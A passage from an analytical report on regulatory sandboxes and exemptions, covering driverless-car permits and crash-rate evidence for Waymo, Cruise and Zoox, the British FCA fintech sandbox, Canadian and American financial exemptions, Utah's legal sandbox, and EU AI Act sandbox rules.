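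Trucking companies have also taken their testing elsewhere, but because California did not allow heavy driverless trucks on its roads until April 2026. Many companies based there tested their largest trucks in states such as Texas, as Carrier Atlas reports, and at least 26 other states have adopted less prescriptive rules than California's. The ban kept early versions of the trucks off California's roads but did not protect drivers in Texas. A state that counts only the crashes inside its own borders will overstate how much such a rule improves safety. More states are now writing truck rules amid public resistance and lawsuits, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026).

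### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had the permits that Uber had tried to operate without. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. It then started to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on 24 October. The DMV said the video Cruise first showed officials ended at the car's initial stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection, and had not told officials about the dragging.

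Cruise's penalties totaled about $2.1 million, which was small for a company of its size. It paid $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid passenger services. It paid another $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for leaving the dragging out of its first crash reports to the agency. In November 2024 it agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors had put more than $10 billion into Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

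Losing the permits mattered far more than the fines. The DMV took 22 days to remove the cars from driverless service, while the FDA took about four years after a failed trial to withdraw its approval of the drug Makena. Requiring a permit let officials end the risk quickly once they knew what had happened, but it did not prevent the crash or make the company candid. Officials found out because a second agency had the information. If companies can choose what one regulator sees, sending data automatically to more than one agency protects people better than a meeting with the company.

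### What a federal exemption allows

NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* sets out four grounds on which the federal government can exempt a vehicle from design standards. Whichever ground applies, the agency must also find that the exemption serves the public interest and must invite public comment.

| Ground | Safety test | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial economic hardship | No set level, but the maker must have tried in good faith to comply | Makers of no more than 10,000 vehicles a year; three years |
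| New safety feature | The feature is at least as safe as the standard it replaces | 2,500 vehicles a year; two years |
| Low-emission vehicle | The exemption does not reduce safety unreasonably | 2,500 vehicles a year; two years |
| Equal overall safety | The whole vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies | 2,500 vehicles a year; two years |

Zoox qualified on the last ground. NHTSA (2026) exempted its car from parts of eight standards between 31 July 2026 and 31 July 2028, allowing Zoox to add up to 5,000 cars in that time. Some of the standards, such as those for windscreen wipers and rear visibility, exist largely to help a driver see. Others cover brakes, window glass and protecting occupants in a crash, which matter whoever is driving. Because the test is overall safety, a car may do worse than the standard in one respect if it makes up for it in another. Better seat belts could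 therefore offset worse brakes, even though seat belts don't protect pedestrians.

The exemption sets conditions on how Zoox operates. According to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, trained remote assistants must always be available, the cars may not run in adverse weather, and children under eight may not ride alone. Zoox must send monthly reports on events such as lane departures and traffic citations. NHTSA can order the whole fleet to stop if it sees an imminent danger. These conditions are part of an "operational authorization" that the agency can tighten or loosen as the technology changes, without granting a new exemption. This makes the federal exemption more like California's staged permit. One important difference is that Zoox could start commercial service under its first authorization.

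The time limit restricts only when the company may build exempt vehicles. Those vehicles stay exempt, under the same terms, for as long as they last. A company that applies for renewal at least 60 days before its exemption expires keeps the exemption until NHTSA rules on the application. NHTSA can end an exemption early if it no longer serves the public interest or if the company obtained it with misleading information.

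NHTSA has also adjusted its rules to fit vehicles that Zoox had already built. Zoox had certified that its cars met federal standards, and NHTSA was investigating that claim. In 2025 the agency granted a demonstration exemption covering all the purpose-built cars Zoox had on public roads. It required Zoox to remove or cover its statements of compliance, and closed the investigation at the same time. In July 2026 an interim rule made commercial exemptions available for vehicles built before the exemption took effect. Exempting the cars put them under explicit conditions, which is better for safety than a dispute over certification. Other companies can also infer that they may still get an exemption if they build their vehicles first.

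NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* (2026) announces a three-year, $5 million project to help develop the first performance standards for driverless vehicles, and lists the design standards the agency plans to rewrite. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency is also working on requirements for how the cars behave on the road, in response to mishaps. If the design standards change before the performance standards are ready, companies will no longer need an exemption or have to meet the conditions that now apply to Zoox.

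Congress has considered going further with the SELF DRIVE Act, which would set federal safety standards, override state laws on autonomous vehicles and let manufacturers leave out steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House subcommittee approved it by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, after Debbie Dingell, one of its original sponsors, withdrew her support (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). The Center for Auto Safety (2026), a consumer group, objected that an earlier draft allowed commercial deployment without public notice or even a minimal federal safety evaluation.

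A separate bill for trucks has had much broader support, passing the House transportation committee by 62 to 2 in May (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). The bill would require a safety case showing that a driverless truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. The wider transportation package still faced petitions and dispute in November, according to Wilson (2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

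### How often driverless cars crash

The best independent estimate comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024.

Crash reports for driverless cars and human drivers were hard to compare because companies had to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside on a driveway, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers merged duplicate reports and removed incidents on private property or with a person driving, which left 736 crashes across all companies. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. The answer was yes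 or maybe for 159 crashes, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel. They compared those 64 with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years, leaving out freeways, where Waymo did not then operate without a driver.

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers five times as many miles and counts outcomes that are easier to define, such as injuries and airbag deployments. The company weights the human crash rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human figure for minor injuries to allow for unreported crashes.

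| Study | Driverless miles | Outcome | Crashes per million miles, Waymo | Crashes per million miles, human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, 2021–2024 | Reportable to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, 2021–2024 | Injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (about 79–85%) |
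| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (about 77–85%) |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (about 85–99%) |

The intervals for Waymo are rough calculations from its published reductions. The true uncertainty is larger because the intervals are calculated as if the human rate were exact. The figure for serious injuries is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

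The size of Waymo's safety advantage depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27. Waymo's figure includes an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to dense streets, while theirs covers the whole urban area. Waymo's current rate in the city is 90% below its own benchmark and would be about 47% below the lower one. Waymo's method probably matches the streets its cars drive on better, but it depends on a national estimate of unreported crashes that may not fit San Francisco.

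The companies write the descriptions in the crash reports, so judging the reports by them could also have made the cars look safer than they were. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort similar reports and found that descriptions sometimes left out injuries and airbag deployments recorded elsewhere on the same form. But even if Teoh and colleagues had missed half of Waymo's reportable crashes, its crash rate would still have been 37% below that of human drivers.

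Empty cars explain part of the reduction in injuries. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang found that 28% of the more serious driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of similar crashes among human drivers. When the driverless car had passengers, the share was 44%. Having fewer people at risk is a real benefit, but Teoh and colleagues point out that it could shrink or reverse if empty robotaxis add to total traffic.

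Injuries to people outside the car are a better measure of other road users' safety, and passengers don't affect the count. Waymo counts seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with the 93 its benchmark predicts. The figures are nine and 65 for cyclists, and eight and 43 for motorcyclists. The independent study had too little data to confirm this. It recorded three Waymo crashes with cyclists, which is compatible with anything from about 60% fewer crashes than human drivers to almost four times as many.

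Insurance claims also suggest that driverless cars injure fewer people, and they avoid some of the problems with police reports. A study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury than among human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than among drivers of the newest cars. Better safety equipment in newer cars therefore explains little of the gap.

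Some critics object to comparing driverless cars with the average human driver, a safety bar that Streetsblog USA (2026) called "way too low". The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a sober, attentive driver would be a harder comparison. No one publishes how many miles such drivers cover, so researchers can't easily calculate their crash rate. The average is still the more useful benchmark for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis now, because it reflects the drivers on its streets.

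All of this evidence concerns one company, Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found 41 potentially reportable crashes involving Cruise cars with no driver, but could not calculate a comparable crash rate without published mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies must report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Jang's study covers every operator, but it compares only the types of crash, not how often they happen. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, which could be true whether driverless cars crash rarely or often.

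### What crash rates miss

Waymo's average safety record has improved while federal agencies investigate specific faults. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after Texas officials said its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin illegally passed a stopped school bus that was loading passengers, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The NTSB is investigating that incident and similar ones, including one two days later. Koopman concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully fixed the problem.

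Nobody was hurt on 12 January, so the incident won't appear in injury counts. The 19 earlier cases don't show that Waymo does worse than human drivers, who also pass school buses. But a software fault can recur across a whole fleet, and this one puts children at risk. It could go unnoticed for a long time if the overall crash rate is low.

In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. The child reported minor injuries, and both the NTSB and NHTSA opened investigations. Shortly before Zoox received its commercial exemption, it recalled software over how its cars handled heavy smoke, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. NHTSA can investigate and seek recalls whether or not a state requires a permit, so federal defect law also protects people in states with light rules.

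Robotaxis can cause problems without crashing. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the city has complained to federal officials about traffic jams on 4 July and cars that malfunctioned during a power outage. If a stalled car delays an ambulance, crash databases will not record the harm to the patient. California's new reports on immobilised cars and its rules for emergency zones address such problems, so they would be worth having even if the cars never crashed.

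### Did the permits make the cars safer?

Waymo has been developing its system since 2009, has spent heavily on it, and expands one city at a time. Any of these could explain its low crash rate, as could the threat of lawsuits or the knowledge that two rivals had each failed partly because of one terrible crash. The companies that failed are no longer in the current data, so today's average reflects a company that survived.

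A simple comparison of Waymo's cities gives no sign that California's stricter rules make its cars safer. Its combined city figures show about 0.76 injury crashes per million miles in California and 0.57 in Arizona, Texas and Georgia, though denser streets could account for the difference. Compared with local human drivers, Waymo's best and worst results are both in California (a 90% reduction in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles), which does not suggest that the strictness of the rules determines the outcome.

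Even a careful comparison of Waymo's cities would have trouble detecting an effect of permit rules on safety. Waymo uses the same technology everywhere, so an improvement it makes to satisfy California will also protect people in Phoenix, and Arizona's lighter rules would then look as good as California's stricter ones. The opposite could happen too, if Waymo learned from easier testing in Arizona and brought a better car to California.

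A fair comparison of strict and lax states would need several companies in each. Some should be new, since a permit probably matters most for a company that would otherwise put a poor system on the road. Every company would have to report its miles by month, place and type of supervision, and every state would have to count crashes the same way. Researchers would need to match streets, hours and weather, and record which software version each car used. They should also follow companies that move to another state or give up. A strict state may look safe because it refused the worst applicants, but the permit has succeeded only if those applicants did not cause the same injuries elsewhere.

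Changes in the law offer the best opportunity to test whether permits protect other road users. California's decision to allow driverless heavy trucks would let researchers follow the same companies in California and Texas, and compare their crash rates before and after each new permit stage. This would take time, because at Waymo's rate of injury crashes, detecting a 25% difference between two groups of states would require around 400 million miles in each. Near misses and traffic violations would give an earlier indication if states recorded them consistently. If Congress overrides state rules first, most of the variation in rules that researchers need will disappear.

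### The people who never agreed

A robotaxi passenger can read the terms and order a different car, but a pedestrian can avoid the trial only by staying off the street. It is impossible to get informed consent from everyone on a public road, and people don't individually consent to sharing the road with new teenage drivers either. But society has settled, over many years, how to license and insure those drivers. A company that tests an unproven system for its own commercial benefit exposes bystanders to a risk they have had no say in.

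A lower average injury rate partly answers this objection, because it means bystanders are probably safer overall. But the figures became available only after the public had been exposed to the cars, and an early version may have been much worse than the current one. The average could also improve while one group, such as children near school buses, faces a new danger. Some people also object to being test subjects even if the test turns out well.

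A public decision usually takes the place of individual consent. Federal exemptions require notice and a chance to comment, so bystanders can object to an exemption but can't block it. San Francisco Supervisor Jackie Fielder wants residents to be able to vote on whether driverless cars may operate in their communities, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*. A local vote would respect the people who bear the risk, but it could keep out cars that would have prevented injuries, including injuries to people who voted to allow them.

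Israel gives bystanders information about driverless trials and compensation if they are injured. *Nascent regulatory sandbox frameworks for AI in Israel* (Cahane and Sierra, 2025) describes the country's 2022 law on these trials, which lets officials waive traffic rules under three-year permits that they can extend to a maximum of nine years. The government must publish where the cars operate, how many there are, the main conditions and any severe safety incidents. A separate law compensates people injured on the road without requiring them to prove who was at fault. In California or Arizona, an injured pedestrian generally has to prove fault, which can mean arguing with a company about how its software made a decision.

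## Do financial sandboxes protect customers, and do their exemptions end?

Customers of a sandboxed savings app have chosen to use it, and a firm can undo a financial loss, unlike an injury, by repaying the money. Financial regulators can therefore protect people in a trial partly by ensuring they are compensated. The British sandbox relaxes fewer rules than people might expect from its name, and most firms that tested on a limited licence in its first year later got a full one. But researchers have mostly studied how the firms fared, not whether their customers lost money. In Canada, special terms for cryptocurrency platforms continued after the trials ended.

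### What the British sandbox relaxes

A firm has to meet five criteria to enter the FCA's sandbox. It must provide or support regulated financial services in Britain, offer something new, be likely to benefit consumers, need the FCA's help, and be ready to test. The FCA counts it against an applicant if its product looks designed to get around regulatory obligations, or if the firm could not compensate customers properly.

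So far, the FCA has kept its sandbox small by turning most firms away. Officials screen each application, and a panel of senior staff then decides, usually within 8 to 12 weeks, according to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*. Rejected firms can't appeal. The FCA's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026) shows that it had accepted 172 of 629 applications (27%) by the end of 2023. In the year to March 2026 it received 142 applications, nearly three times as many as the year before, and accepted 14, though some decisions may still have been pending.

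Applicants also submit a test plan that sets out how many customers will take part, what they could lose, how the firm will handle complaints, and how it would close the test early. The FCA asks what the firm will compare its results with, which is a start towards a control group. Tests normally last about six months.

The FCA can then use several tools, only some of which relax regulation. The figures below come from its 2017 review of the sandbox's first year and its 2019 self-assessment of all its services for innovative firms, *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate*.

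| Tool | What it relaxes | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted authorisation | No named rule, but the FCA judges the firm in proportion to a small test and limits its business | 41 firms by April 2019, including existing firms that changed their permissions; the most used tool in the first year |
| Informal steer | Nothing; the firm gets an early opinion and relies on it at its own risk | 149 by April 2019, across all the FCA's innovation services |
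| Individual guidance | Nothing; the FCA explains how it reads its rules for this test | No number in the 2017 review |
| Waiver or modification | One of the FCA's own rules, but not national or international law | No number in the 2017 review |
| No-enforcement letter | The FCA's disciplinary action during the test, but not the firm's liability to customers | No number in the 2017 review |

Restricted authorisation is a limited licence, not a waiver. Firms must show that they meet the FCA's basic conditions for doing business, like any applicant, and accept legally binding limits on, for example, the number or type of customers. The FCA processed these applications in about 60% of the usual time for insurance intermediaries and payments firms. That figure excludes the weeks of help that firms received before they applied, so the total time saved was smaller.

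The sandbox could not relax the rules that blocked some firms. Start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance often could not meet the initial requirements for insurers, which include a large capital reserve, and the FCA did not let them test without that reserve. They could instead sell policies that an established insurer underwrote, so a well-funded company would still be responsible for paying customers' claims.

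The FCA now tells applicants that its sandbox "is not regulatory exempt". This is accurate for the small licence, but less so for waivers and no-enforcement letters. Without a count of how often the FCA has used those two tools, outsiders can't tell how often the sandbox has lowered a legal duty. The British sandbox's record comes mostly from firms with small licences, so it is weak evidence that waivers are safe.

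### How customers are protected during a test

The FCA considered making firms cover all customers' losses in a test, including investment losses. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Guide to Promoting Financial & Regulatory Innovation* (2018) describes two objections: small firms could not have afforded it, and customers with nothing to lose might have behaved differently from ordinary ones, which would have spoiled the test.

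The FCA chose to agree safeguards with each firm, on top of a standard set. Retail customers should not bear the risks of the test. They can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes, and they can turn to the national compensation scheme if the firm fails. Sophisticated customers may agree to limit their claims if the firm tells them about the test and the compensation available.

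The extra safeguards depended on what could go wrong. Several firms sent money abroad by converting it into a digital currency and back. In many of these tests, the FCA made the firm guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. Another firm promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of its market value, interest-free. If too many homes went unsold, the firm could have been unable to lend what it had promised, so the FCA required it to have enough extra capital to cover those loans.

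In one test of automated advice, customers received their report immediately but were told not to act on it until a second message confirmed that it was suitable. This gave a qualified adviser time to check the software's work and let the firm test the whole process without exposing customers to its mistakes.

These protections are sensible, and in some respects customers had more of them than they would have had with an ordinary firm. The FCA reported that every test in the first year followed its standard safeguards. But this is little evidence of how customers fared, because a firm could meet every condition and still give bad advice if nobody had foreseen the fault.

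Six months may also be too short to reveal the harm some financial products cause. A missing payment is noticed within days, so a brief test can reveal a lot about a payments app, but poor pension advice may not leave anyone worse off until they retire. Investments are also harder to test because a fall in the market hits many customers at once. If 1,000 people use an investment app while prices are rising and none of them loses money, the firm has only tested the app in one favourable market. The rule of three would then put the upper limit on the risk of loss too low, because it assumes that customers' results are independent.

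### What happened to the firms

In 2024 Giulio Cornelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, published the best-known independent study of the British sandbox in the *Review of Finance*. They looked at whether taking part helped young firms raise capital, stay in business and obtain patents. Allen reports that they concluded sandboxes helped firms raise money and innovate.

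*When regulation enables innovation*, a promotional article from The Global City, says that sandbox firms were 50% more likely to raise funding than comparable firms and secured 15% more investment on average. It attributes these figures to an unnamed independent study. The same figures appear in a 2020 working paper by Cornelli and colleagues, which compared firms that entered the sandbox with firms that did not.

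The extra money has at least two possible explanations. The sandbox may have reduced investors' uncertainty about whether a firm would get a licence, which would help a sound business. Or investors may have treated admission as an endorsement, which Cornelli and colleagues could not rule out. In that case, some of the extra money may have gone to firms in the sandbox at the expense of equally good firms outside it.

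The FCA's survival figures have a similar weakness. About two years after the first group entered, 76% of the accepted firms were still active in Britain, compared with 57% of the rejected applicants. The groups were small, with 24 firms accepted and 45 rejected, and a gap this large would arise by chance more than one time in ten. The FCA had also selected firms that were ready to test and had enough money to do so, and those firms would probably have lasted longer anyway. The FCA acknowledged that it could not know how each firm would have done without its support.

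A firm's survival matters to its customers to some extent, because a firm that is still trading can answer complaints and pay compensation. But a firm can also survive by overcharging or selling people products they don't need. Cornelli and colleagues warned that their results did not show that sandboxes made society better off overall. Sandboxes often cost public money to run, and they noted that regulators also have to consider consumers' welfare and financial stability.

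### The missing evidence on customer losses

The capital a firm raises and the patents it obtains don't measure whether its customers lost money. In its 2019 evaluation, the FCA tried to assess benefits to consumers, mainly through case studies. It described cheaper advice, easier access to insurance and established companies copying new products. It said it could not isolate its own contribution to these changes or measure the effect on competition, for example as a percentage fall in prices.

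One test did measure an outcome for customers against a comparison group. HSBC and a start-up called Pariti tried an app that let people set automatic rules for saving. Customers saved about 30% more than in the same month a year earlier, and about 20% more than similar people outside the trial. The second figure is more useful, because savings might have risen that year without the app. But it doesn't show whether some customers saved too much and then had to borrow to pay their bills.

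The FCA also reviewed a sample of the recommendations that two automated advice services had given customers. Both firms had received help from its Advice Unit, which is separate from the sandbox. The findings were mostly positive, but the firms needed to disclose costs better and write clearer reports. Checking real recommendations comes much closer to measuring consumer protection than counting patents does, and the FCA could run this kind of review for every firm that leaves the sandbox.

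A researcher would need to follow customers for several years after the test to find out whether the sandbox protects them. The study would have to compare losses, upheld complaints and compensation per customer with the figures for people using an established product of the same kind. It should include customers of firms that closed, because leaving them out would miss some of the worst outcomes. The FCA requires a final report from each firm within three months of the end of its test, so the report can record problems such as failed payments but comes far too early to judge a pension.

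### Whether a live test was necessary

Even a small risk to customers would be hard to justify if regulators could answer the same questions without involving them. The 2019 UN and Cambridge report found that live tests were mostly unnecessary for settling regulatory questions. It focused mainly on financial inclusion, meaning access to financial services for people who lack them, and called sandboxes "neither necessary nor sufficient" for that purpose.

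The report did accept that sandboxes have benefits, and regulators can point to lessons firms learned only by dealing with real customers. About a third of the firms that tested in the first British group significantly changed their business model before a wider launch. One closed its test early because too few people wanted the product. The tests of currency transfers exposed problems with volatile prices, fees and the availability of exchanges. The transfers themselves went well, and one firm completed every payment from Britain to South Africa within an hour, at rates 5% to 50% better than the best alternative.

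Most of these lessons are commercial and helped firms decide what to sell and at what price. The UN and Cambridge finding was about regulatory questions, such as whether a product needs a licence. Both claims can be true, because a live test may be the only way to learn whether customers understand an automated adviser, but a lawyer at the FCA could say which rules apply to it after reading a description.

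The FCA's experience with large companies supports the case for advice. It found that they often needed no formal regulatory tool, but that contact with the regulator gave them the confidence to develop products faster. An advice office could have provided much of that contact. The FCA also now counts it against applicants if they could answer their question without live testing. If officials apply that criterion strictly, the sandbox will expose customers only when there is something to learn from testing with them, and other firms can use an advice service.

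### When special terms outlast the trial

Firms usually leave the British sandbox by getting a full licence. A firm with restricted authorisation must apply to the FCA to have its limits removed, and the FCA then checks whatever it did not need to check for the small test. Most of the firms that tested this way in the first year went on to full authorisation.

Unlike under accelerated approval, the default favours customers. If the firm never applies, or the FCA is not satisfied, the limits stay in place and the firm can't expand, so a firm that wants to grow has a reason to finish the process.

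In Canada, by contrast, ordinary securities rules did not fully take over when the sandbox trial for cryptocurrency trading platforms reached its end date. Provincial securities regulators had admitted the platforms on tailored terms. In *Sandbox Fictions* (2025), Douglas Sarro found that the regulators kept using those terms to oversee the platforms long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox.

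The platforms were still regulated, since tailored terms impose duties. Those terms may have been better than the alternatives if the ordinary rules fitted these businesses badly. But when special terms continue indefinitely, officials have in effect made a new rule one firm at a time. The public has less chance to comment than it would on an openly proposed rule, and nobody has to show that the trial justified the change.

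Sarro also found that regulators tended to tailor protections in advance when a risk resembled one they knew from traditional securities. Otherwise, they tended to wait until customers had suffered harm serious enough to draw public attention to the regulators' inaction. This seriously weakens the argument that sandboxes help officials spot new risks early, because officials were supposed to be learning about the unfamiliar risks.

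The Canadian record is weaker evidence of regulatory capture, because officials who miss an unfamiliar danger may be too close to the firm or may not understand the product. Sarro concluded cautiously that the record lent "at least some weight" to the concern that sandboxes put innovators ahead of consumers. It covers a single, unusually risky industry, so it can't show how often exemptions become permanent elsewhere.

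### Two American exemptions that ended

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gave two companies special treatment and ended it for both in June 2022. Neither decision was based on a completed trial showing whether the product was safe.

Upstart uses a model to assess borrowers, based on information such as their education and work history. In 2017 the CFPB gave it a no-action letter, which said that staff did not intend to recommend enforcement under fair-lending law over its use of the model. The CFPB issued a new letter in 2020. In 2022 Upstart wanted to add many new variables to the model, and the CFPB said it would need time to review them. Upstart asked to give up the letter so it could make the changes without waiting, and the CFPB agreed.

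Payactiv lets workers draw part of their wages before payday. In December 2020 the CFPB approved its product under a separate sandbox policy. The approval protected the company from claims that it was lending without following federal credit rules. The CFPB later told Payactiv that it was considering ending the approval because the company had made public statements that wrongly suggested a CFPB endorsement. Payactiv then asked the CFPB to end the approval, saying it wanted to change its fees.

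Both companies stayed in business under the general law, so the exemptions formally ended as they should. But the CFPB had assessed particular versions of the products, and each company left when it wanted to make changes. Upstart's exit ended both the promise of no action and the special scrutiny that came with the letter. An exemption that a firm can drop when supervision becomes inconvenient protects customers less than one that requires the firm to pass a review before it changes the product.

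Payactiv's case also shows why the stamp of approval matters to customers as well as investors. People may take a regulator's permission to test a product as a sign that the product is good. The FCA tries to limit this by discouraging firms that mainly want an endorsement.

The CFPB let both policies lapse in September 2022 but still accepted requests to try new ways of disclosing information to customers (Nabil 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes*). Nabil attributes the end of the sandbox policy to the CFPB's lack of interest under the Biden administration. A policy that depends on who runs the agency can end before anyone has learned much from it, and a later administration can restore it just as easily.

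### Complaints in Utah's legal sandbox

Utah's sandbox for legal services is a useful comparison because its regulator publishes data on complaints and harm. The state's Supreme Court set it up in August 2020 to let companies owned by non-lawyers, and some other organisations, provide legal services normally reserved for lawyers, such as completing marriage, business and immigration forms. Nabil reports that more than 30 organisations had entered by late 2023, whereas many American financial sandboxes have struggled to attract firms.

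A regulator can divide complaints of harm by the number of services, then track that rate over time and compare it between providers. If the rate rises suddenly, officials can spot a problem while the provider is still under supervision. The British sandbox would be much easier to judge if the FCA published a similar rate for each type of product.

A complaint rate can still be far below the harm rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clients make 10 valid complaints about 50,000 services, or one per 5,000. If only one harmed client in 20 complains, 200 clients were harmed, or one per 250 services. Many clients of a cheap legal service could not recognise a badly drafted form, and an error in a will may stay hidden until the client has died.

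The rate also depends on the denominator. If one client buys four services and a single mistake spoils all of them, the rate per service will look lower than the rate per client. A provider that completes thousands of routine documents could also have a low overall rate even if it handles immigration cases badly, so officials would need separate rates for each kind of service.

Even an accurate rate needs a comparison, because lawyers also make mistakes and some of the sandbox's clients would otherwise have had no legal help. A stronger study would take a random sample of files from sandbox providers and from ordinary law firms doing the same work, remove the names, and have independent lawyers look for errors. The reviewers would find mistakes that clients had missed, and the results would not depend on how readily each group of clients complains.

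## What European and British AI sandboxes relax

Like the FCA's sandbox for finance, the EU's AI sandboxes relax few rules. Participating companies are protected from some fines and may reuse some personal data, but they must still meet the AI Act's requirements before selling their products. Britain's sandbox for medical AI tests ways of proving that a device is safe but doesn't change the rules for selling one. Newer plans from the Council of the EU (where national ministers meet) and the British government would let officials suspend rules outright.

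### From application to exit report

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that helps run critical infrastructure or keeps a lift safe. The company that develops such a system, called the provider, must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The sandbox covers the period before the sale.

The European Commission's *Article 58* sets out what the Commission, the EU's executive, must put in its detailed rules for sandboxes, including the entry terms. Any provider that meets the selection criteria can enter, the national authority must answer applications within three months, and small companies normally pay nothing. The rules must also ensure that sandboxes "keep up with demand", which on paper makes them more open than the FCA's sandbox, which turns most applicants away.

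The company and the authority then agree on a plan for a limited period of development and testing. Article 58 sets no maximum length, and the authority can extend the period. An extension is less dangerous here than under accelerated approval, because the product stays off the market in the meantime. If the company wants to test its system in real-world conditions, the two must agree on safeguards specifically for that test.

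ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, which gives the wording in force since July 2026, sets out the authority's duties during the test. Officials advise the company, look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and check whether the company's measures against them work. If the system uses personal data, the data protection authority also takes part.

Any significant risk identified during testing must be adequately mitigated. If no effective mitigation is possible, the authority can suspend the test or the company's participation, temporarily or permanently, and must tell the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. Because suspension depends on there being no effective mitigation, a company might argue that a fix is coming and ask to keep testing in the meantime, and the authority would need enough technical knowledge to disagree. Article 57 also tells officials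 to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation", which will worry anyone who shares Allen's fear that sandboxes turn regulators into promoters. But officials keep their ordinary powers over the company.

When the test ends, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and the results. The bodies that assess and police AI products must count the report in the company's favour and speed up the conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent", but the report can't replace the assessment. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*, under the Commission's draft rules the report would not have the legal effect of a declaration of conformity, the provider's formal statement that a system complies.

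The public may never see the exit report, because both the company and the authority have to agree to publish it. Authorities must publish annual reports that cover incidents, or summaries of those reports, so people could learn that a sandbox had incidents without finding out which products were involved.

### What the company is spared

If a company keeps to its plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, no authority can fine it for breaking the AI Act. The same protection covers other laws, such as data protection law, if the officials who enforce them actively helped supervise the test and gave guidance on compliance. But nobody can waive the Act's own requirements, and Ringe dismissed an earlier draft as a marketing trick for that reason.

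The company remains liable for any damage the test causes to third parties. Economists who study law tend to favour combining this liability with relief from fines, though the relief will bring faults to light only if the plan obliges the company to report them. There is also a gap when the authority's guidance turns out to be wrong, because a company that followed it in good faith escapes a fine and anyone it harmed has to claim damages under national law, with whatever burden of proof that law imposes.

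European sandboxes also relax the legal limits on using personal data for purposes other than the one it was collected for. The European Commission's *Article 59* lists ten conditions under which a sandbox participant may reuse such data to develop, train and test a system. The system must serve a substantial public interest in health or public safety, the environment, energy, transport and infrastructure, or public services. The company must need the data to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and be unable to meet them with anonymised or synthetic data. It must also keep the data in a separate, protected environment and delete it afterwards.

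A company that wants to train software to spot sepsis early, using records hospitals made while treating patients, could qualify because health is on the list. Software that ranks job applicants for private employers would not be eligible, however carefully the company guarded the data.

A more important condition for safety is that the processing must not lead to any decision affecting the people the data describe. The sepsis company could compare its software's warnings with what later happened to the patients, but under this provision doctors could not act on them. Physical risk is therefore low, and the main danger is a leak of private records. People keep their other rights under data protection law, according to the European Commission's *Recital 140*, an explanatory passage in the Act.

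### A late start and few places

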